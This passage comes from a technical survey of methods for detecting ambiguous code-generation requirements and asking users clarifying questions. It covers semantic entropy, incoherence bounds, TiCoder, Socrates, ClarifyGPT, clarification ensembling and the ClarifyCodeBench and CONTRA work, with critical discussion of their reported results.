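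| Code-MUE | 0.31 | Which program the user receives |

None of these measures takes into account why programs differ.

Researchers mostly evaluate the measures by how well they predict incorrect code, which is not the same as predicting ambiguity. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen incorrect program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for DSDE with four models and 0.79 to 0.83 for SDE. DiffTrust, Valentin and colleagues' tool for estimating incoherence, reached only 0.53 to 0.69.

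Most of this gap probably comes from something other than distance, such as differences in test inputs, time limits or handling of crashes. SDE counts each pair of clusters once and incoherence counts it twice, so on the same inputs SDE is exactly half of incoherence, except where both programs crash. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the two should have almost the same AUROC. In a separate check of time limits with GPT-4o-mini, He and colleagues list a score labelled "SE", apparently ordinary entropy over their own clusters. It reached 0.824, compared with 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE.

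Implementation seems to matter just as much when a model judges equivalence. In tests by He and colleagues, another baseline, entropy over clusters from a model judge, reached 0.61 on LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o-mini. Bouchard and colleagues reached 0.86 with the same model and benchmark, also from ten samples, though at a higher temperature and with their own judge and prompt. Across five models, their scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 on Python but only from 0.63 to 0.70 on Java. When they replaced the judge with a model trained to compare ordinary sentences, it put nearly all programs in one cluster, and most results were close to guessing.

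### What incoherence implies about error

Valentin and colleagues proved that incoherence sets a lower limit on how often a model is wrong. Let f(x) be the one correct output for each input x, and let the error be the probability that a sampled program gives some other output on a random input. Then

incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

The probability that two randomly drawn programs P₁ and P₂ disagree on a randomly drawn input x is at most twice the error. If P₁(x) and P₂(x) differ, they can't both equal f(x), so at least one program is wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the probability that at least one program is wrong. By the union bound, that is no more than the sum of the probabilities that each program is wrong. Each of those probabilities equals the error, so the sum is twice the error.

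If the user wants unique elements, three of the ten samples are wrong on the pair with duplicates and one is wrong on the empty list, so the error is 0.20. If the user wants to keep duplicates, the error is 0.40. Incoherence is 0.30 in both cases, which implies only that the error is at least 0.15.

Incoherence sets no matching upper limit on the error, because programs that all misread the requirement in the same way have an incoherence of zero. If all ten programs returned unique elements but the user wanted duplicates, the error over the same two inputs would be 0.50.

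Valentin and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives, because a model with zero error must have zero incoherence. This holds for detecting errors, but not for detecting ambiguity. If the requirement says "each listed once" and one program in ten crashes on an empty list, the incoherence correctly indicates that the model makes errors, but treating it as a sign of ambiguity would be a false positive.

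The proof also requires every input to have a single correct output. A user who hasn't thought about duplicates might accept either reading, so the samples can disagree without any being wrong. He and colleagues encountered a similar problem on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries and often allow several valid results. They grouped programs there by whether they met conditions taken from the specification, instead of by exact output, but DSDE's AUROC was still only 0.67.

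### How many samples are enough?

A method can compare only the readings of a requirement that its sampled programs implement. If each program has probability q of implementing a particular reading, the chance that none of k independent samples implements it is (1 − q)^k. For q = 0.1, that chance is 35% with 10 samples and 7% with 25.

The same expression gives the number of samples needed. Suppose we want at most a probability δ of missing any reading that the model adopts with probability ε or more. We need (1 − ε)^k ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives k log(1 − ε) ≤ log δ, and dividing by log(1 − ε), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

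k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

The smallest sufficient k is the right-hand side, rounded up. With δ = 0.05, this is 29 samples for ε = 0.1 and 299 for ε = 0.01. The second number is far more than any of the methods normally draws for one requirement.

Richter and Papadakis apply this formula to single programs. They draw one at a time and stop as soon as a second cluster appears, so they draw the full number of samples only when all the programs agree. Valentin and colleagues apply the formula to pairs. Each trial draws two new programs and one input and checks whether the outputs differ. If 299 trials, which require 598 programs, show no difference, they can conclude with 95% confidence that incoherence is at most 0.01. Estimating incoherence to within ε takes far more trials than detecting it. Their formula for the number of trials is log(2/δ)/(2ε²), which gives 18,445 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

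In their experiments, Valentin and colleagues save money by drawing ten programs once and reusing them in every trial, so the guarantee covers only those ten programs. Running them on more inputs can reveal more differences among them, but not a reading that none of them follows. Even the full guarantee doesn't rule out readings rarer than ε, including one that the user has in mind but the model never implements.

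Predicting errors can take far fewer samples. He et al. found that three programs and three inputs gave 93% of the AUROC they got with ten of each, in about two seconds per task. But if a reading has a probability of 0.1, three samples would miss it about 73% of the time. A setting that predicts errors well on average may therefore be poor at finding less common readings.

### How much error does incoherence detect?

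Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and the hand-verified MBPP tasks. They drew ten programs per task at temperature 0.6 and created 1,000 inputs by mutating the benchmarks' own. For each input, they compared one random pair of programs. They used the benchmarks' reference programs to find out which tasks contained errors.

On average, incoherence was above zero for 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% of those on HumanEval. When incoherence was zero, meaning the programs never disagreed, the mean error (the average chance of a wrong output) was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

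They also varied the number of programs with GPT-4o. The costs are for the whole benchmark:

| Programs per task | Detected, MBPP | Detected, HumanEval | Cost, MBPP | Cost, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | $0.87 | $0.44 |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 | $0.89 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 | $2.22 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 | $4.45 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 | $11.11 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 | $22.21 |

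Adding a second program helps most, because disagreement can't be measured with only one. Sampling 50 programs instead of 10 costs about five times as much, roughly ten cents per MBPP task instead of two, but detects only 9 to 11 percentage points more of the tasks with errors.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval, with almost no extra computation. But the extra disagreement may come from new coding errors as well as from other readings of the requirements, so this doesn't show that a higher temperature would improve clarifying questions. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 had a smaller effect, raising detection from 68% to 74% on MBPP and from 66% to 72% on HumanEval.

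Mean incoherence on MBPP ranged from 0.05 for Claude 4 Sonnet to 0.30 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, even though all the models received the same requirements. If incoherence reflected only how ambiguous the requirements were, it should have been much more similar across models.

Detection rates varied just as much among models. On HumanEval, incoherence was above zero for 92% of the tasks on which Llama 3 8B made errors, but for only 30% with Claude 4 Opus and 28% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4 Opus had a mean error of 6.3% over all tasks and 6.0% on those with zero incoherence, so agreement among its programs was almost no evidence that they were correct. The Claude models date from 2025, and not every strong model followed their pattern. DeepSeek R1 had a similarly low error of 7.2%, but incoherence was above zero for 75% of the tasks on which it made errors.

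## How can a disagreement be put to the user?

A measure such as semantic entropy can show that a question is worth asking, but it doesn't supply one. The ten invented samples for the shared-elements requirement, for example, split seven to three over duplicates. A tool could ask the user about this in three ways:

| Form | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | If a value occurs more than once in both lists, should the result repeat it? | Understand the wording and write an answer |
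| Proposed output | For ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]), should the result be [1]? | Check one result and accept or reject it |
| Multiple choice | If both lists contain a value more than once, how often should the result contain it? (a) Once. (b) More than once. | Pick a general rule |

ClarifyGPT asks open questions. The other two forms come from program synthesis, where researchers were asking users about differences between programs before language models could write code.

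### Distinguishing inputs before language models

A program synthesizer searches for a program that fits a specification, often just a few examples of inputs and outputs. Examples can be as ambiguous as sentences. For instance, the output [2,3] for the input ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) fits both readings of the shared-elements requirement.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, used distinguishing inputs to synthesize small programs without loops, such as ones that manipulate the bits of a number. Their synthesizer finds two programs that fit every example so far, along with an input on which they give different outputs. It then queries an oracle, such as a user or an older program that computes the same thing, for the correct output on that input. The answer becomes a new example and rules out at least one of the two programs.

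In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), Jha and Seshia return to the method and recommend it when there is no complete specification, or when checking a program against one takes a lot of computation, because the synthesizer needs to check correctness only when a single program remains that fits all the examples. That check is still necessary because the correct program may not be among those the synthesizer can build. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes the search as starting with one candidate and looking for another program that matches it on all inputs seen so far but differs on a new one. If no such program exists, further questions of this kind are pointless.

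*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) describes a dialogue, called conversational clarification, that asks the user to settle disagreements between candidate programs. The system, FlashProg, extracts data from a text file after the user highlights a few examples. It runs its top-ranked program and up to ten alternatives on the rest of the file, and asks about the first place where they differ. When extracting authors from a bibliography, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. Each question is about a case that actually occurs in the user's file.

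Mayer and colleagues tested this with 29 people on three extraction tasks. Participants made significantly fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface, and they weren't significantly slower. Another version of the interface let them read the program in plain English and swap parts of it. Only 13 participants used that feature, while 27 used the questions, so most seemed to prefer judging outputs to reading programs. However, more than 50 other people dropped out of the study, and those who stayed may have liked the tool more.

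### TiCoder: accept or reject an output

Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, adapted this approach to language models. Synthesizers for small, specialized languages could use a solver to find distinguishing inputs, but Lahiri and colleagues saw no equivalent for mainstream programming languages. Their tool, TiCoder, has a language model propose the tests instead:

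1. The model writes a set of programs and a set of tests from the requirement. Each test has an input and a proposed output, which may be wrong.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test and ranks the tests by how evenly they split the programs.
3. It shows the user the top test and asks whether the proposed output is right. The user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef", short for undefined.
4. After a "Yes", TiCoder removes every program that gives a different output. After a "No", it removes every program that gives the proposed output. After an "Undef", it removes nothing.
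5. It repeats the ranking and the question with the remaining programs until it runs out of tests or reaches a preset number of questions.

The user then receives the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, the 2024 paper on TiCoder, ranks tests by dividing the smaller of each test's pass and failure counts by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. Crashes count as neither passes nor failures. For the ten samples, the test that expects [1] for ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]) has seven passes and three failures, so it scores 3/7, or about 0.43. A test that expects an empty result for ([],[1,2]) has nine passes and one crash, so it scores 0. TiCoder would therefore ask about duplicates first. Seven programs remain if the user accepts [1], and three if they reject it. An accepted test also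 stays with the code as a check on later changes, unlike ClarifyGPT's distinguishing inputs.

Lahiri illustrates TiCoder with the same requirement. The user first accepts [2,3] as the output for ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]), then rejects [2,2] for ([1,2,2],[2,2,3]), and this rejection removes the programs that keep duplicates. Only the second test separates the two readings of the requirement, so TiCoder's ranking would normally put it first.

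The answer "Undef" is for inputs that the program was never meant to handle, such as -4 for a square-root function that accepts only nonnegative numbers. A ranking that ignores crashes can put such inputs at the top. On one MBPP task, the top test used an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gave a score of 8/11, or 0.73, because the crashes were not counted. The benchmark's own solution also crashed on the empty list, so the answer was "Undef" and the question removed none of the programs.

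### How much did TiCoder's questions help?

The benchmark experiments in both papers use the reference solution to simulate the user. In 2022, Lahiri and colleagues reported that pass@1 for Codex, an early OpenAI code model, rose by 22.49 percentage points on MBPP after one question and by 37.71 after five. On HumanEval, the gains were 24.79 and 53.98 points.

The 2024 experiments used 100 programs and 50 tests per task, and added a version in which the user supplies the correct output after rejecting a test. The table shows pass@1 for two of the seven models. The last column shows the share of tasks for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

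| Model and benchmark | No questions | Yes/No, 1 question | Yes/No, 5 questions | With corrected output, 1 question | With corrected output, 5 questions | Any of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 48.25% | 68.42% | 81.97% | 76.97% | 87.71% | 89.75% |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.13% | 81.56% | 83.70% | 84.78% | 85.79% | 87.35% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.49% | 51.66% | 74.37% | 57.25% | 84.50% | 91.49% |
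| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.72% | 76.10% | 79.49% | 81.37% | 82.54% | 89.02% |

A single question accounts for most of the gain with GPT-4. TiCoder only selects among programs the model has written, so the last column shows the highest score it could reach. On MBPP, GPT-4 came within two points of that score. For 12.65% of the tasks, none of the 100 programs was correct, so no question about their differences could have led to a correct one.

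These gains are hard to attribute to resolved ambiguity. A simulated user who knows the reference solution can reject a buggy program as easily as one that follows another reading of the requirements. The baseline score is also for a randomly chosen program, whereas TiCoder's is for its top-ranked program. The results don't include a score for that ranking without any questions, so some of the improvement could come from the ranking alone.

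The paper's summary figures also call for some caution. It reports an average gain of about 46 points after five questions, but the gains in its results table average 33.5 points. One small model, CodeGen-6B, scores above the ceiling on HumanEval after five questions, which should be impossible.

### The study with fifteen participants

The 2024 paper also tested TiCoder with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri later described them all as professional developers.) Each participant completed three tasks based on MBPP, each with a different assistant. Each task had five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had written. Participants had up to 15 minutes to pick the correct program or conclude that there wasn't one.

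The control assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked about two tests and removed programs that conflicted with the answers. One assistant proposed an output for the participant to accept or reject, and the other asked the participant to supply the output.

| | No questions | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mean time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
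| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The improvement in correct answers was statistically significant only for accepting or rejecting outputs (p = 0.001). Cognitive load was significantly lower with both kinds of question, but the differences in time weren't significant.

Removing one or two programs makes even a random guess 5 to 13 percentage points more likely to succeed, but that is far less than the 44-point gain. The study provides less evidence about ambiguity, because the researchers wanted participants to know exactly what the program should do, so participants were mostly looking for bugs rather than choosing between interpretations of the task. For example, the original MBPP wording of one task doesn't specify how many sequences of lowercase letters an underscore may join, but the study's wording specifies two.

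One test shows how much the form of a question can affect the answer. The task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. When the assistant proposed 0 for the list [1,2,4,6], every participant correctly accepted it. When they had to supply the output themselves, half answered 0 and half 3. Seeing the right answer evidently helped, but the researchers acknowledge that a proposed answer of 3 might have misled some participants in the same way.

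### Socrates: choose a rule

A proposed output settles what the program should do on one input, but the user may not see which general rule is in question. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead ask the user about a whole class of inputs. In one of their examples, a table has several rows for the same user, and the question is whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

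Their tool, Socrates, represents each question as a precondition, which describes the class of inputs, and several postconditions, which describe possible outputs. A question is valid only if every candidate program satisfies exactly one of the postconditions whenever the precondition holds. After the user picks an answer, Socrates removes every program that doesn't satisfy it.

Socrates scores a question partly by its disambiguation power, the share of candidates that it removes after the least helpful answer. If n_i of the N candidates satisfy postcondition i, then

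disambiguation power = 1 − max(n_i) / N.

The multiple-choice question about duplicates splits the ten samples seven to three, so its disambiguation power is 0.3. A question about empty lists splits them nine to one and has a power of 0.1. Now suppose the program that crashes on an empty list instead leaves repeated values out of the result. The duplicates question then needs a third answer, "not at all", and the split becomes six, three and one. Its power is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, because even the most common answer rules out four of the ten programs. For questions with two possible answers, this measure and TiCoder's score give the same ranking, since both increase as the split becomes more even.

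An even split helps little if the user can't understand the question, so Socrates subtracts a complexity penalty, λ × C, from the question's power. C measures complexity, for example by counting the question's basic conditions, and λ sets how much complexity matters. With λ = 0.02, a question with a power of 0.4 and four basic conditions scores 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32. One with a power of 0.6 and 15 conditions scores 0.6 − 0.30 = 0.30, so Socrates would rank the simpler question higher.

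Searching for the best precondition and answers together would take too long, so Socrates searches in stages. It finds conditions under which pairs of programs always differ, and combines them into a precondition that separates as many pairs as possible. It then groups the programs by how they behave under that precondition and merges the groups into at most four answers of similar size. GPT-4o then translates the logical conditions into English. The process repeats until all remaining programs behave the same.

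Some of the resulting questions are less natural than the one about rows per user. Another example from the paper is close to asking about a single input. The user has to imagine a two-by-two table with -1 and 0 in the first column, then choose between statements about the number of rows and the value in one cell.

### How well did Socrates work?

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks in four domains: 80 on transforming tables, 15 on transforming JSON (a format for nested data), 37 on editing batches of images and 25 on searching for images. For each task, they generated candidate programs that fit two input-output examples. Socrates found the intended program every time. Two earlier tools in which the user gives the output for a concrete input solved 77.5% and 76.2% of the table and JSON tasks, and a third solved 85.5% of the image tasks.

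Barnaby and colleagues prove that their algorithm must succeed if the candidates include the correct program and the user always answers correctly. Their evaluation met both conditions, using a simulated user, so the perfect score was expected. The other tools mostly failed because they compared programs only on a fixed set of inputs. Socrates avoids this by reasoning about the programs' logic, which is feasible in small, specialized languages but much harder for ordinary Python.

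The study with people gives better evidence about question format. Eighteen computer science students correctly answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of those that asked for an output. Average response times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds.

| Domain | Multiple choice | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
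| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |

The comparison gave multiple choice some advantages. Without it, students had to type out whole tables or select every relevant object in a photo, so a typo or a missed object counted as a wrong answer. Students could also guess correctly fairly often among three or four options, but almost never for a whole table. The gain from multiple choice was smallest for tables, which are perhaps the closest of the four domains to the list-processing tasks in MBPP. The study also didn't test TiCoder's easier task of accepting or rejecting an output, so it can't show whether multiple choice works better than that.

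Some of the errors may have been legitimate differences in interpretation. In one JSON task, students had to build a dictionary mapping each object's name to its id. One student left out an object with no id, but the reference program included it with an empty value. The task description printed in the paper doesn't mention missing ids.

### Wrong answers and users with no preference

A careless answer does the most damage when a tool uses it to remove programs. In TiCoder, one wrong answer removes every correct program, which is why the 2024 paper considers an option to skip a question essential. Socrates has the same weakness, and it typically asks four or more questions per task. If a user has an independent 88.5% chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of answering four correctly is about 61%. At the 64.1% accuracy that students reached when supplying outputs, that chance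 falls to about 17%.

ClarifyGPT adds the user's answers to the requirement instead of using them to remove programs, so the model writes the final program from a requirement that includes any wrong answers. The model must also interpret the reply to an open question. If the user writes "yes, keep duplicates", it is still unclear whether ([1,1],[1]) should give [1,1] or [1]. But an open question lets the user explain further or describe a behavior that none of the samples has.

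Users may also have no preference. They can say so in reply to an open question, but TiCoder's closest option is "Undef". Choosing it removes no programs, so other tests with repeated values keep their high scores and TiCoder may soon present another one. Socrates is designed for the user to choose a rule, and an arbitrary choice can have side effects. Suppose a user doesn't mind whether the result contains duplicates but wants it to follow the order of the second list, and the only program that does so keeps duplicates. Choosing "once" at random would remove that program.

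No form of question solves the problem of a shared misreading. If all the programs returned unique elements and behaved alike, neither Socrates nor ClarifyGPT would ask anything. TiCoder might happen to show a test with repeated values, and a "No" from a user who wanted duplicates would then remove every program. But TiCoder's ranking would not favor that test, because it would score 0, like every other test that all the programs pass.

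## Does disagreement mean the requirement is unclear, or that the model made a mistake?

A clarifying question is useful only if the user can settle the disagreement behind it. Three of the ten invented samples for the shared-elements requirement keep duplicates, and only the user knows whether that is right. Another sample crashes on an empty list, but asking the user about it wouldn't help because the crash is a bug in the program.

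*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that shop online. An agent may be unsure what to buy because many products are similar, or because the user asked for a shirt without giving a size or color. The agent should be more cautious in the first case and ask the user a question in the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases from a single confidence score.

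### The same signal from two causes

Outputs alone can't show what caused a disagreement. Suppose the user adds "each listed once" to the shared-elements requirement, and the model writes the same ten programs again. The three that keep duplicates are now wrong, although they followed a plausible reading of the original wording. But the programs still form clusters of six, three and one, so entropy, incoherence and every other measure based only on their outputs stay the same.

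Cluster size also doesn't reliably distinguish unclear requirements from model mistakes, since an unusual reading may appear in only one sample and a common bug in several. For example, He et al. group programs that stop with the same error, so if three of the ten samples crashed in the same way, they would form a cluster as large as the one that keeps duplicates.

Researchers usually assume the cause of disagreement in advance. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) use disagreement to predict incorrect code. They assume that each requirement has one correct behavior and exclude tasks that allow several. Under this assumption, as with incoherence, any disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. ClarifyGPT compares outputs similarly but attributes every disagreement to the requirement.

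A model's errors can come from gaps in its knowledge or from random sampling, and *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from ambiguous input. In one of its examples, the model Gemma 3 27B always named the right voice actor for a cartoon character when it picked the most likely token at each step, but sometimes named the wrong one when it sampled at random. ClarifyGPT compares programs written at temperature 0.8 but writes the final one at temperature 0, so random sampling could lead it to ask the user about a bug that the final program would not have contained. Taparia and colleagues warn that the three sources overlap, because an ambiguous prompt spreads probability over several interpretations and so increases random variation too.

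### Conflicts on clear and ambiguous requirements

Comparing clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks can show how much disagreement is due to ambiguity. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, built a benchmark called Orchid for this purpose. They took 1,304 Python tasks from an extended version of HumanEval and from BigCodeBench, and had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one in four ways:

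| Type of ambiguity | Example | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Keep the strings that contain a "pattern" | Literal text, or a regular expression |
| Syntactic | Sort a list and return the unique elements "in it" | In the sorted list, or in the original |
| Semantic | Remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list | Drop every number that repeats, or keep its first copy |
| Vagueness | Return the product of "the digits" | All digits, or only the odd ones |

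DeepSeek-V3 also judged each rewritten requirement and redid it, up to five times, if it wasn't natural or didn't affect the code. People then checked all 1,312 ambiguous versions of 328 tasks, which took more than 246 hours. They didn't individually check the other 3,904 versions.

The digit example is less convincing than some others. The original task asked for the product of the odd digits, but few programmers would guess that from the vague wording. Samples would probably all multiply every digit, so they would agree with one another and still fail the tests.

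Each model wrote five programs per requirement. The conflict rate is the share of program pairs whose results differ on at least one of the benchmark's tests. It seems to compare only which tests each program passes, so two programs that fail the same test with different outputs would count as agreeing. The table shows the rates for the 328 tasks that people checked, half from each source.

| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, original | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
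|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 23.96% | 38.61% | 50.12% | 47.62% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.67% | 22.07% | 16.89% | 28.06% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83% | 17.45% | 17.07% | 26.23% |
| Claude-3.5 | 16.83% | 21.16% | 12.68% | 24.01% |
| GPT-4 | 14.09% | 28.29% | 22.80% | 31.42% |
| All five models pooled | 30.60% | 36.45% | 51.04% | 57.28% |

Ambiguity increased conflict in nine of the ten comparisons within a single model. The exception, CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, solved only 6% of the original tasks, so most of its programs were wrong to begin with.

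However, programs also conflicted often on the original requirements. Suppose half of all requirements are ambiguous, and we compare one random pair of programs for each. With Qwen-2.5-Coder's conflict rates on HumanEval, 80% of conflicts would come from ambiguous requirements (22.07 / (22.07 + 5.67)). With GPT-4's rates, the figure would be 67% on HumanEval and 58% on BigCodeBench. A figure of 50% would mean that a conflict gave no information about ambiguity.

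Pooling the programs of all five models gives only 54% and 53%. Programs from different models disagree much more than programs from the same model, but they do so almost as often when the requirement is clear as when it is unclear. The pool includes CodeLlama's many faulty programs, so a group of stronger models might do better.

Some of these conflicts may not be errors, since BigCodeBench tasks often allow several valid results even as originally worded. GPT-4's figures on that benchmark may also be unreliable. Its pass@1 fell by 29 to 30 points for all four types of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. Such a uniform drop looks more like a technical problem than an effect of the wording.

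Yang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each requirement was ambiguous. Precision, the share of flagged requirements that were ambiguous, was mostly close to 50% and never above 58.5%. Each test appears to have had as many clear requirements as ambiguous ones, so flagging at random would also give 50%. Claude-3.5 flagged every semantically ambiguous BigCodeBench task, but its precision was 50.3%, which implies it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear original tasks.

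For these models, from 2023 and 2024, disagreement was therefore better evidence of ambiguity than the model's own judgment. When Qwen-2.5-Coder was asked directly whether the HumanEval requirements were ambiguous, its precision was 50% to 54%, compared with an implied 80% for a conflict between two of its programs. But asking caught more of the ambiguous requirements, because a single pair of programs conflicted on only 22% of them.

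### Does the disagreement vanish after a clarification?

One way to separate the causes is to clarify the part of the requirement that may be ambiguous and sample again. If the programs differed over whether to keep duplicates, they should agree once the requirement specifies that each value should appear once. A bug in handling empty lists should appear about as often as before.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this idea into a measure. A model writes several clarifications of an input, and a model then answers the input several times with each clarification added. If Y is the answer and C the clarification, the entropy of all the answers together splits into two parts:

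H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C).

The conditional entropy H(Y | C) measures how much answers to the same clarified input still vary. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. Hou and colleagues attribute the mutual information to ambiguity and the conditional entropy to the model.

The shared-elements requirement might have two equally likely clarifications, "list each value once" and "keep duplicates", with one program in ten crashing on empty lists under each. The programs would then show four behaviors, with shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the total entropy would be 1.02 nats. Within each clarification, the nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. The difference is the mutual information between clarification and behavior, which is 0.69, or ln 2, the entropy of an even choice between two readings. If the requirement had already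 said "each listed once", all valid clarifications would mean the same thing, so the mutual information would be zero and only the 0.33 from the bug would remain.

Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labeled for ambiguity. Ordinary semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the mutual information reached 0.72. Semantic entropy was much better at detecting mistakes than ambiguity, with an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting wrong answers to school math problems.

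The result also depends on the quality of the clarifications. Using those that AmbigQA's annotators had written raised the AUROC to 0.90, so the model's own clarifications evidently missed many of the real ambiguities.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) tested a different method. They showed a second model ten answers to the same question and asked it whether the disagreement came from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. To check its labels, they clarified the questions and sampled again. Uncertainty fell sharply for questions labeled ambiguous but hardly changed for those where the first model lacked knowledge.

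None of these experiments used code, and the closest test had weaker results. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) applied clarification ensembling to AMBROSIA, a set of questions that a model has to translate into SQL queries. With three models, the method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.58.

The model's mistakes can distort the estimate of ambiguity in both directions. Suppose two clarifications mean the same thing, such as "list each value once" and "leave out repeats", but the model makes more errors with one wording. The answers then depend on the clarification, and a clear requirement looks ambiguous. If the model instead ignores the clarifications and always writes the same program, an ambiguous requirement looks clear.

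Nahum and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many different interpretations the clarifications express, without generating any answers. On AMBROSIA, this method raised the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.64 and used fewer than 200 output tokens per question instead of about 5,000. But it also counts interpretations that lead to the same answer. For code, a difference in interpretation matters only if it changes what the program does, and checking that usually requires running programs.

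### Can models find what is missing?

A clarification helps only if it supplies information missing from the requirement. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can find what is missing by asking questions. Two PhD students deleted information from LiveCodeBench competition problems without rewriting the rest. Of the 419 resulting tasks, 199 lack one piece of information, 169 two and 51 three. Each missing piece has a "gold" question and an answer taken from the deleted text. The benchmark also includes 80 complete tasks as controls, on which a model should ask nothing.

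At each turn, the model either asks one question or returns a program. Another model, GPT-4o, judges three times whether the question matches a gold question, and the majority verdict is used. If the question matches, the model receives the gold answer; otherwise, it receives a reply that the requirement isn't ambiguous on that point.

The main score, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), rewards models for asking gold questions early. Let h_i be 1 if question i matches a gold question that hasn't come up yet, and 0 otherwise. For n questions and K gold questions,

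TKQR = Σ h_i / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest value possible with n questions.

Suppose a task has two gold questions and the model asks three questions. If its first and third match, the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The highest possible value is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 0.92. If its second and third match instead, the score is 0.69. But a model that asks a single gold question and stops gets a perfect 1, even if two other pieces of information are still missing, because the highest possible value with one question is 1. TKQR therefore needs to be read alongside recall, the share of gold questions that the model asks.

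| Model | TKQR | Questions per task | pass@1 after asking | pass@1 with complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.12 | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
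| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.21 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Coding skill was only weakly related to skill at asking questions. GPT-5 wrote the best programs and GPT-4o the weakest, but GPT-4o had a slightly higher TKQR. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 solved similar numbers of complete tasks, but their TKQRs were 0.30 and 0.07, respectively. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before it replied didn't improve its questions either.

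Most of the models asked too few questions. The tasks have 1.65 gold questions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly 0.3 per task. When two pieces of information were missing, even the best model asked about both in only 8% of tasks. Three models always asked about missing numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, but no model asked about more than 17% of the gaps in how a collection of items works.

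### CONTRA: testing one question at a time

ClarifyGPT has the opposite problem of asking too many unnecessary questions. CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues also developed, tries to avoid both problems by starting with questions instead of disagreements:

1. A model lists possible questions about the requirement over several rounds, until two rounds in a row add nothing new. It writes two plausible answers to each question.
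2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behavior, and questions that the requirement already answers. To reject a question as already answered, it must quote the text that settles it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for one answer and three for the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question only if the majority output of one group differs from the majority output of the other on at least one input.
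4. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, and uses the user's replies to choose the next question or stop.

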